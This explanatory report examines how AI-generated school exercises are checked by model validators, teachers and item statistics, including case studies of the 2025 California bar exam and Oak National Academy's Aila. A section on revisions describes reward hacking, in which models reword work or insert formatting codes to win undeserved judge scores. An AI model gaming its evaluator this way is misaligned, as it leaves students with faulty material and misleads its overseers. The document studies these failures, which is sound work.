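Researchers in other fields use this method, and their results show why each kind of fault should be counted separately. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, took 120 correct solutions and changed one digit in 60. In the other 60, it misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digits. A fault counted as caught only if the model objected to the altered step and not to the original one. Four model judges labeled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. A validator for worked solutions might have the same weakness, and a test that used only wrong numbers would not reveal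 it.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in records of AI agents doing medical tasks. A rule-based program caught 71 percent of them, a majority vote of model judges caught 87 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent. The test's original grader caught 91 percent overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. For exercises, these results favor pairing a model with fixed checks, such as comparing the numbers in the story with those in the expression.

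Programs do even better when the faults are the kind their rules cover. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tested checks on research claims, a rule-based checker caught all 553 planted faults, while a model judge caught 342 and one with a calculator caught 319. The judge with the calculator was also less consistent, giving the same verdict in all five runs on 259 of 504 sets of evidence, compared with 396 for the plain judge. A tester should therefore run each validator several times and report the spread.

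Planting known faults also shows how many a validator misses, which a count of its correct rejections does not. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers, or 83 percent. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the model found only 60 percent of them. A teacher who sees only a validator's rejections, most of them justified, could easily overestimate how many faults it catches.

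The method's main weakness is that planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones. If the tester changes the headset's key to $50 but leaves a worked solution that ends in $48, the validator can find the contradiction without doing the mathematics. A generator that treats the two percentages as cancelling out would write a wrong solution to match its wrong key, so the tester should change both the key and the solution.

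The study by Wei and colleagues shows how much planted faults can differ from real ones. For half of their 64 questions, they planted a fault by showing the teachers a learning objective that belonged to another question. The majority of the teachers recognized all 32 mismatches, since a question about mangroves plainly doesn't test the carbon cycle. But they also rejected 11 of the 32 questions shown with their original objective, all of which Phi-2's filter had passed as a match. Unlike the planted faults, these were near misses. Exercises that teachers have already sent back, together with the corrected versions, are probably the best source of realistic test faults.

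## Why one model grading another's output misses errors

Phi-2's filter passed near misses that Phi-2 had written. Larger models have this problem too. A model often fails to catch faults in its own output and in the output of similar models.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose 40 of 1,000 generated exercises are faulty. A validator that misses 10 percent of faults, whichever model wrote them, lets 4 through. A validator that tends to miss the kinds of faults the generator makes might miss 60 percent and let 24 through. Both could do equally well on a test with faults that a person planted, because those may not be the kinds the second validator misses.

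Adding a second similar validator hardly helps. Suppose no model of this kind recognizes 22 of the 40 faults, while each validator catches the other 18 eight times in nine. One validator then misses 22 + 2 = 24 faults, and a second can catch only the last 2:

| Checks | Faulty exercises that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One validator with the generator's blind spot | 24 |
| Two such validators | about 22 |
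| Three such validators | about 22 |
| One such validator and one that misses 10 percent independently | about 2 |

If two similar validators missed faults independently, the second would catch 40 percent of the 24 faults the first missed, leaving about 14. The more their misses overlap, the closer the number left is to 24.

### Shared errors

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they tend to pick up the same misconceptions and misread questions in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong option. Among 71 models answering four-option questions on many subjects, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random.

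Some of that agreement would occur among people too, because a good distractor tempts everyone. But a validator that chooses the same distractor as the generator still passes the exercise. In blind solving, for example, if the solver gets half of the wrongly keyed exercises wrong, and 60 percent of those wrong answers match the key, it confirms 30 percent of the wrong keys.

Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. Question difficulty explained little of it.

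Goel and colleagues also tested whether a judge model's similarity to the model it grades affects the marks it gives. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers to hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent to 41). For all nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between the judge and the answering model, even after controlling for the answering model's accuracy. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

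*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that the two made many of the same errors. Switching to each vendor's more capable model did not remove the overlap.

### Preference for a model's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose the better of two summaries. All three models tended to choose their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models' preference for them grew as recognition improved. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though Panickssery and colleagues say it isn't proof.

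A validator usually judges one exercise as pass or fail, without comparing it with another. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this simpler task. Twelve models judged whether code would pass specific tests, and the researchers ran the code to get the right answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it passed if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written the code.

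GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so the 20-fold difference is between two small error rates. Ten of the other judges had ratios between about 0.8 and 2.2. Still, choosing a validator by overall accuracy can be misleading, because most of GPT-5's few errors could be in judging its own work.

Researchers disagree about whether models approve their own wrong answers out of favoritism. A model's code may fail a test because the model misunderstood the task, and it would then approve the code because of the same misunderstanding. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose the replacement almost as often. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the measured self-preference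 to uncertainty about hard questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no self-preference in any of three model families after adjusting for how people had scored the same answers.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After accounting for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A likely explanation is that each model has its own misunderstandings as well as those it shares with others.

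The remedy depends on why the grader misses errors. Hiding the author's identity would help if the cause were favoritism, but it can't correct a misunderstanding. When Jin and colleagues hid the author's identity, the effect remained.

The only direct comparison on school material here shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), models wrote illustrated explanations of school science and mathematics problems, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored the results out of 100:

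| Author of the explanation | Gemini's score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.8 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 67.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 |

GPT-5 ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. Not all of the 20.6-point gap is self-preference, because GPT-5 also gave the three unrelated models an average of about 5 points more than Gemini did. The comparison covers only 20 problems and doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth.

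### Leniency toward plausible work

*SLMJury* (2026) measured how instructions affect whether a judge accepts fluent but wrong solutions. When the prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient and give partial credit, the model began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell by about 10 percent. In effect, it was now judging whether the attempt was reasonable instead of whether the answer was correct.

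Strict instructions don't reliably fix this. They made another small model, Phi-4-mini, doubt correct verdicts when it could reason at length, and its accuracy fell by about 12 percent. The best judges barely changed with either instruction. A platform therefore probably gains more from a stronger validator than from a stricter prompt.

Model judges can also fail to notice that the task itself is flawed. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a university algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the submitted "proofs" zero, but model judges gave marks for invented mathematics that reached the requested conclusion. On another flawed problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro took marks off a solver that had correctly pointed out the flaw.

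This tendency is especially harmful in a validator, which is meant to look for faults in the exercise, so the prompt should state that the exercise may be faulty.

### Verdicts that contradict their own reasons

CODE-GEN's validator sometimes approved a question in its written reasoning and then rejected it. A language model writes its output word by word, and its verdict doesn't have to follow from its explanation. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't influence it.

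Models generally judge better when asked to give their reasoning before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many models judged worse when the prompt allowed only a verdict, although some of the strongest did as well or better without the reasoning. It also found that judges often gave one answer a higher score but chose the other in a direct comparison.

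*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a way to measure contradictions by having a second model decide whether each verdict agrees with its explanation, without judging the code. A platform could do the same and rerun any check whose verdict and explanation conflict. Reversing the verdict automatically is riskier, as Mai's garden problem showed.

It is better still to have a program work out the verdict when it can. *ReverseMath* (2026) creates new problems by hiding a number in an existing problem and asking for it, so the system has the answer in advance. The verifier model returns its own answer, or reports that the problem has no unique answer or that the text reveals the hidden number. If it returns an answer, a program compares it with the hidden number. The verifier can still solve the problem incorrectly, but it can't reject a problem after returning the right answer.

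### Revisions that satisfy the validator

A refinement agent revises an exercise using the validator's reasons for rejecting it, so it may satisfy the validator without fixing the fault. Suppose a validator objects that the egg exercise never gives the size of a carton. The refinement agent changes "4 cartons" to "4 standard cartons" and the validator passes it, although the student still doesn't know how many eggs there are.

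In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model repeatedly revised an essay using another model's feedback and scores, while people graded the same versions by the same criteria. The study defines reward hacking as a gap between the two sets of scores. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the 2024 study showed that this gap can appear without anyone instructing the model to exploit its evaluator.

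Jin and colleagues measured what happens when a wrong answer is accepted early. They had models answer medical questions, then check and revise the answers for five rounds. Depending on the question set, 67 to 96 percent of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent ended up correct.

The risk is greater if a platform trains its generator on the validator's scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on grade-school mathematics problems, with a small model that had the right answers judging each solution. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. The model being trained had started to add extra brackets and web-page formatting codes that led the judge to give undeserved high scores. A refinement agent that isn't trained on the scores is unlikely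 to discover such tricks, but it can still learn from the feedback which wording passes.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy addresses all of these causes:

| Remedy | Helps with | Doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Validator from another model family | Self-preference and one family's own mistakes | Mistakes common to most models |
| Hiding the answer and reasoning | Persuasive wrong solutions | The same mistake made again |
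| Tools that compute | Arithmetic and geometry | A wrong reading of the story |
| Several judges voting | Random slips | Mistakes the judges share |
| Narrower questions | Overlooked details | Faults that no question covers |

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. They measured the gain from checking as how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. In the invented example, the share of sound exercises rises from 96 to 97.6 percent with the similar validator, a gain of 1.6 points, and to 99.6 percent with the independent one, a gain of 3.6 points. In the study, gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

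Strong models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, probably because they already do so while solving. Qwen3 models reconsidered their work in 96 percent of solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for older models. A generator that has already fixed the mistakes it can detect will usually find nothing when it checks again.

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than on factual recall questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. This suggests that another model will help more with the answer key than with realism, since a validator that doesn't know how baseball counts innings can't work out the rule by reasoning.

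Models from different companies can still make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. One of these pairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instead of choosing a second validator by company, a platform could test several candidates on the same known faults from the generator's real output and choose the one that catches the most faults the first validator misses.

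*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors were presented as someone else's. Checking in a fresh session, without the generator's conversation, should therefore help. But *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call.

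Hiding the answer as well doesn't always stop a model from repeating an error. When the models in Jin and colleagues' study solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 percent of the time. Those were small models reading medical images. Blind solving should work better on word problems, because mathematics has more independent ways to reach an answer.

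Calculations can catch errors that a second language model might miss because it shares the first model's misconceptions. *VeriGeo* (2026) describes a system that uses calculations to check generated geometry questions, including whether the figure can exist. On average across five models, only 29 percent of the questions passed without repair. The system repaired some of the others and rejected the rest, including 58 percent of those from GPT-5.4. The checks may have rejected some sound questions, but the results show that even a recent model can make many errors in geometry. For word problems, a model still has to translate the story into a calculation, and that step is the weak point.

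**Several judges voting.** Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine:

```
effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)
```

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

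People disagree about many of these sentences, so some "errors" may be defensible answers. But even where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel of models was worth only about 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 such votes, so people aren't fully independent either.

Voting still helps against random slips, such as those that cause false alarms in blind solving. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-model majority reduced self-preference without eliminating it. When the models are all too lenient, a stricter rule may work better than a majority. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a proof-grading system that takes the lowest of three models' scores when the scores are close, because model judges tend to be too generous. The equivalent for exercises is to reject one if any validator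 objects. This increases false rejections. Three independent validators that each reject 4 percent of sound exercises would together reject about 11.5 percent.

Narrow questions are harder for a validator to answer wrongly than broad ones. If an exercise never gives the number of eggs in a carton, a validator asked "Is this exercise solvable?" can mistakenly say yes, but one asked "Which words give the number of eggs in a carton?" would have to quote text that isn't there. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one general judge with five specialized ones, each checking either the final answer or one kind of reasoning error. Their verdicts closely matched those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.93, though this was measured on the same data used to develop them.

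*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another way to divide the work. One agent goes through a solution piece by piece and lists possible errors, and a second judges whether each is real. The design relies on the observation that models confirm errors more easily than they find them. For exercises, the first agent could list every number the solution needs, and the second could check whether the text gives each one.

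Narrow questions can also cause false rejections. Jin and colleagues converted each accepted answer into a small visual test, such as asking which side of an image shows a feature. The tests caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that had passed, but also rejected 12.1 percent of the right ones. In the invented example, those rates would mean catching about 6 of the 24 faulty exercises that had passed and rejecting about 116 of the 960 sound ones. The trade-off is reasonable when many answers are wrong, but poor when only 4 percent of exercises are faulty. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges considered one criterion at a time.

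### Why an imperfect validator can still be useful

Human graders also make mistakes and disagree, so it is unfair to compare model validators with a perfect reader, and a platform that replaced them with one human would still miss some errors. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored one answer on a Thai law exam at 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models scored it at 5.5, 5.5 and 6. This is a single striking case, and the models' agreement doesn't make them right, since they may share an error.

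How much people agree depends on what they are rating. In *EduIllustrate*, 20 raters agreed well on whether an explanation was logical (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the layout of diagrams (0.32). The model judge also matched people closely on logic and poorly on layout. A low agreement score can therefore mean that the criterion is vague, in which case a better model won't help much.

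Models can also catch some of their own mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Accepting every step would only have matched the solving score, so the checking added information.

Even the validator with the shared blind spot reduces the number of faulty exercises from 40 to 24 per 1,000, but the net improvement depends on what happens to the sound exercises it rejects. If it has MathWiz's false rejection rate of 12 percent, it will reject about 115 of them. If a refinement agent then rewrites those and introduces a fault in one out of ten, the validator would miss 60 percent of the new faults. About 7 more faulty exercises would get through, offsetting almost half of the 16 it had caught. Going back to the original problem instead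 of rewriting the exercise, where there is an original, avoids most of these new faults.

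## Teacher review and classroom results after the automatic checks

After the validators check an exercise, a platform can publish it, revise it, send it to a person for review or discard it. The best choice depends on how many students will see the exercise and what they could lose if it is faulty.

### Choosing what to do with an exercise

In the example of a validator that shares the generator's blind spot, 24 of the 869 exercises that pass (2.8 percent) are still faulty. Suppose a faulty exercise wastes five minutes for each student who gets it, and a teacher can read an exercise in one minute. If only one student will see an exercise, releasing it unread wastes an average of 0.14 minutes of student time, so reading it first isn't worthwhile. If 300 students will see it, the average waste is 42 minutes. Reading an exercise first saves time overall if about eight or more students will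 see it.

This calculation doesn't work for a graded exam, where a wrong answer key can cost someone a place on a course or a licence to practise. There, a specialist should read every question whatever the validators found. A reasonable policy looks like this:

| Validators' findings | Practice for one student | Bank shared by many students | Graded exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | Publish, and sample some later | One person reads it, then publish | Specialists review it, then try it out unscored |
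| Story or wording fails | Revise once, then fall back on the original | Revise and repeat all checks | Revise, repeat all checks and review again |
| Solvers disagree with the key | Discard | Send to a person | Send to a specialist |
| Still fails after revision | Use the original | Discard | Discard |

Sending an exercise to a person makes more sense than discarding it when it would be hard to replace, for example because a teacher wrote the original question or few exercises exist on the topic.

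### Sampling the exercises that passed

Reviewers who read only the rejected exercises never see the faults that the validators missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the exercises that passed.

In the same example, the validator rejects 131 exercises, and a teacher who reads them all confirms that 16 are faulty. She then reads 100 of the 869 that passed and finds 3 faulty ones. At that rate, about 26 of the 869 are faulty, so the validator catches about 16 of 42 faulty exercises, or 38 percent. The true figure in the example is 40 percent.

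The estimate is rough because it depends on only three faults. Based on the sample, the passed exercises could contain anywhere from 5 to 74 faults, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 18 to 75 percent. Even if a sample of 100 had no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of passed exercises are faulty, a reviewer has to read about 300 of them and find no faults.

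Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the validator's, since crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment mostly adopted the labels a model suggested. The platform also needs a new sample whenever it changes the generator or a validator, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

### Eight teachers and 212 problems

The classroom study by Walkington and colleagues shows what teachers change after the validators finish. The eight teachers, who had almost 15 years of experience on average, each chose four to eight practice problems from one unit of a published curriculum. They had already surveyed their students' interests and used the system to personalize the problems. After up to five rounds of automatic revision, the teacher could accept the result or ask for changes.

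The teachers created 212 problems and accepted 166 of them (78 percent) as they were. They made 179 edits to the other 46, almost four per problem. The main kinds, which cover 159 of the edits, were:

| What the teacher changed | Edits |
|---|---|
| Topic of the story | 48 |
| Mathematical clarity or vocabulary | 25 |
| Quantity or unit | 20 |
| People's names | 17 |
| Local setting | 16 |
| Choice of numbers | 16 |
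| Unrealistic details | 10 |
| Reading level | 7 |

Teachers reported no mathematical errors, but a teacher who accepts a problem unchanged may not have solved it first. Most of the 25 edits to clarity or vocabulary adapted the problem to the lesson. One teacher wanted the word "credit" in the problem, and another wanted the variable *g* changed to *d*. One teacher found inappropriate content that had passed the automatic checks.

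The students were less satisfied than the teachers. The researchers collected 422 sets of comments from 237 students, and 235 of the sets mentioned the topic. In 160, students said they disliked the topic or had no connection to it, and in 83 they said they liked it. Some sets evidently counted as both. One student was listening to a Taylor Swift song when a problem about her came up and called it "perfect". Another said the problem wasn't interesting "mainly because I hate Taylor Swift".

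The validators could not have checked any of this, because the system didn't have the teachers' class lists, the vocabulary of the current lesson or the results of the interest surveys. A platform could supply all of these, and a validator could then check that a problem uses the term "credit" or goes only to students who chose the topic. Several students asked for similar features, such as a way to enter their own interests.

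More information would not satisfy every student. One objected to the whole idea, writing, "I don't want to like math, this feels awful." Pupils in the EDUMATH trial mostly preferred the generated problems, but Walkington and colleagues point out that students who express such preferences may still have complaints they mention only when they can comment freely.

Some of the students' comments point to faults that both the validators and the teachers had passed. Six were about realism, and another 18 complained about unclear mathematics, including "I couldn't figure out if it was a positive or negative". Some of these students may have struggled with the topic rather than the wording, but the comments alone don't show which students did.

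### What students' answers reveal

Once enough students have tried the same exercise, their answers give better evidence than comments. Test makers look at the exercise's **difficulty**, its **discrimination** and how often students choose each wrong answer. Difficulty is the share of students who get the exercise right, so a high number means an easy exercise. Discrimination measures whether students who do well overall also do better on this exercise.

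Suppose that 40 students answer the headset exercise, whose true answer is $48, while the key says $50. The table splits them by their scores on the rest of the test:

| Option | 20 strongest students | 20 weakest students |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | 15 | 5 |
| $50 (stored as correct) | 4 | 11 |
| $52 | 1 | 2 |
| $60 | 0 | 2 |

According to the key, 38 percent of the students are right. A simple measure of discrimination is the strong group's success rate minus the weak group's, here 20 − 55 = −35 points. A negative number means that weaker students did better, which should rarely happen with a sound exercise. With the key corrected to $48, the discrimination becomes 75 − 25 = +50 points.

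Unexpected answers can also show that an exercise is missing information. The egg exercise never states the size of a carton, so if several students answer 10 instead of 18, they have probably assumed cartons of ten.

An exercise that only one student sees has no such statistics, but the student's answer still gives some evidence about whether the key is correct. Suppose that 1 percent of keys are wrong and that a student usually gets 90 percent of similar exercises right. If the platform marks her answer wrong, the chance that the key is wrong rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. For a student who usually gets half of them right, it rises only to about 2 percent. The platform could therefore run a new blind solver, or show the exercise to a teacher, whenever it marks a strong student's answer wrong. It could also pool all the rewrites of one original exercise and check whether students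 do much worse on them than on the original.

### AnaQuest and the distractors that experts could not tell apart

In a study of exam questions at a US university, experts' ratings did not show differences that appeared in the students' answers. Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Who Your Students Are*, tested AnaQuest, a method for prompting GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions for a course on how people interact with computers. Before the exam, students wrote short answers to two open questions a week for eight weeks. AnaQuest's prompt included these answers and the learning objective, and told the model to base the wrong options on the students' misunderstandings.

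The final exam mixed these questions with others that ChatGPT wrote from a plain prompt and eight by an instructor with more than ten years' experience. The instructor also picked the final options for the AI questions. Each of the 57 students took one of two versions, both of which had all eight human questions and five from each AI method.

Shimmei and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds discrimination to the one that Acquaye and colleagues used for simulated students:

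```
chance of a right answer = e^(a × (ability − difficulty)) / (1 + e^(a × (ability − difficulty)))
```

Here *a* is the discrimination, and a higher *a* means the question separates strong and weak students more sharply. If a question is one unit harder than a student's ability, the student's chance of answering correctly is 38 percent when *a* is 0.5 and 12 percent when *a* is 2.

The researchers applied the same formula to each wrong option, using the chance that a student believed it. ChatGPT's wrong options were so obviously wrong that only very weak students believed them, while AnaQuest's were closer to the instructor's. On a measure of distance between two sets of options, AnaQuest's were 14 from the instructor's and ChatGPT's were 37. Three instructors who did not know where each question came from had rated questions from all three sources about equally.

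This is a small study, with fewer than 30 students for each AI question, and the researchers excluded 9 of the 28 questions because their estimated difficulty was extreme. They judged questions by their similarity to one instructor's, which isn't the same as quality. For whole questions, ChatGPT's had the highest average discrimination (1.07, against 0.85 for the instructor's and 0.89 for AnaQuest's), and test makers usually want high discrimination. The finding about wrong options is more convincing because it fits the validators' weak results on distractors in CODE-GEN and the physics study.

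### The February 2025 California bar exam

California's bar exam shows what can happen when candidates take a graded exam before anyone has such statistics. Its 200 multiple-choice questions used to come from a national nonprofit, the National Conference of Bar Examiners. For February 2025 the State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers, used its own questions so that candidates could take the exam remotely. Kaplan, a test preparation company, wrote 117 of them, and 54 came from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students.

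In October 2024, staff noticed that these questions left gaps in several topics, mostly in criminal law. They asked ACS Ventures, the consulting company that analyses the exam's statistics, to write the missing ones. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* (2025) explains that the company ran prompts through ChatGPT and gave the output a standard structure. The company did not check the questions for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. The exam included 29 of its questions, some of them from an earlier trial.

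People then vetted them. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Panels drawn from 17 people, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, judged every question without knowing who had written it. ACS Ventures ran the panels.
2. A single legal expert checked keys and edited questions in all seven subjects. The National Conference employs 14 experts, two per subject.
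3. The admissions office checked grammar and style and approved the questions.

The expert skipped 23 questions at this stage. The State Bar told the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam, but this seems to be true only because it requested a final review twelve days beforehand. By then the State Bar had printed the exam materials and uploaded the questions. The expert found 60 questions that needed small corrections and six that might be legally wrong, and all of them stayed in the exam.

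Afterwards, ACS Ventures analysed the answers, and the State Bar dropped 29 questions from scoring. The table combines figures from the petition with those in the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026):

| | ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
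| Statistical problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Dropped from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Dropped for negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possibly legally wrong, according to the expert | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The expert did not suspect legal errors in any of the ChatGPT questions, yet these questions had by far the highest rate of negative discrimination. In three of the six that the State Bar dropped, another option was more popular than the stored answer. In one of them, 34 percent of candidates chose the stored answer and 50 percent chose a different one. This pattern can come from a wrong key, two defensible answers or a wrong option that misleads well-prepared candidates, and the petition doesn't give the cause.

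The State Bar reported that the ChatGPT questions it scored had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to Kaplan's 0.21. But that average leaves out the six worst questions, and including them lowers it to about 0.13.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of using AI because the ChatGPT questions covered different topics, many of them in criminal law, and came late in a rushed process. Kaplan's lawyers had also edited their own questions several times before submitting them. The rates are uncertain too, since there were only 29 questions.

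The reviewers missed many of the problems that showed up in the statistics. The panels had marked 12 of the 29 dropped questions as fine, and the expert had approved all 25 that he saw in his first review, after making his own edits. Counting all 29 judges the reviewers harshly, because the State Bar dropped eight of them mainly to reach its planned number of scored questions, and some of those had good statistics. But 17 of the 29 had negative discrimination, a serious flaw that means weaker candidates did better on them than stronger ones.

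Statistics can also mislead. The expert thought one Kaplan question on contracts might be legally wrong, although its difficulty of 0.62 and discrimination of 0.11 were both within the target range. The 62 percent of candidates marked correct equals the combined share who chose either of two options, which suggests that the scoring accepted both. Another question seemed almost impossible, with only 3 percent answering correctly, but the likely cause was a software fault that stopped most candidates from answering it.

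The National Conference avoids much of this by adding 25 unscored questions to each exam. It scores a question only in a later exam, and only if the question's statistics were good. The State Bar had time to try out only 49 questions in advance and used the best 35. An online platform could copy the method by adding a new exercise to a graded quiz and not counting it until enough students have answered.

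ACS Ventures also wrote questions, ran the panels that judged them and picked which ones counted. The auditor criticized this combination of roles because it created the appearance of a conflict of interest, although the company judged its own questions most harshly in its analysis. The California Supreme Court accepted the scoring but "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025), and ordered a return to the national questions for July. The State Bar plans to recruit 21 experts, three per subject, for its own future questions.

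### Oak National Academy's Aila

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in the UK that provides free lessons, leaves the release decision to the teacher. Its AI assistant, Aila, builds a lesson and its quizzes step by step, and the teacher can change every part. According to Oak's official record *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* from December 2024, a separate model screens each lesson for harmful content and can block it. Oak also uses AI models to judge and compare versions of Aila.

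*Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes these judges. GPT-4o rated 4,985 lessons on 24 qualities, 19 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the rest as true or false. Lessons consistently scored low on whether quiz options were similar enough to challenge students, so the team asked 20 of Oak's teachers to rate that quality in individual questions. After excluding one teacher's unreliable scores, the team had ratings for 311 questions.

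The model was much stricter than the teachers and gave a lower score on 75 percent of the questions. The teachers explained what made a good distractor: it belongs to the same category as the right answer, has similar grammar and reflects a common misconception. Clark and colleagues added these points and some examples to the model's instructions, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
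| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Within one point of the teacher | 50% | 61% |
| Model lower than the teacher | 75% | 62% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Agreement improved but remained low. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the team seems to have tested the new instructions on the same 311 questions it used to develop them. Only one teacher rated each question, so it is unclear how much the teachers would have agreed with each other.

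Clark and colleagues prefer a judge that is too strict, since it is more likely to flag real problems. That makes sense when a person reads the results to find weaknesses in a tool. A strict judge is less suited to the automatic revision loop the team planned to add, in which an agent improves a lesson before the teacher sees it.

A randomised trial tested Aila with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (2026). Teachers in the Aila group spent about 49 minutes less per week on preparation than those who avoided it, and independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial doesn't compare AI with no AI. Aila also had limited influence on the resources, because the Aila group used it for only about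 7 percent of lessons in an average week and often adapted what it produced, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*.

New teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most. They are probably also the least able to spot a wrong answer. Urquhart (2026) similarly writes in *Choosing AI for your school?*, an article on Oak's website, that accuracy is teachers' top concern and that non-specialists and early-career teachers may not notice errors. Aila keeps a teacher in charge of every lesson, but teachers can check accuracy only if they know the material. A subject specialist who samples finished lessons would catch errors that a non-specialist accepts.

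### The UK's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, sets out what AI products for schools and colleges in England should do. Several of its standards bear on generated exercises:

- **Purpose:** suppliers should state what the product is for and show that it does this.
- **Claims:** suppliers should not exaggerate, and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence".
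- **Testing:** suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions for safety before release.
- **Reliability:** the product should "consistently perform as intended".
- **Complaints:** a formal process should let users raise safety problems and get them resolved quickly.

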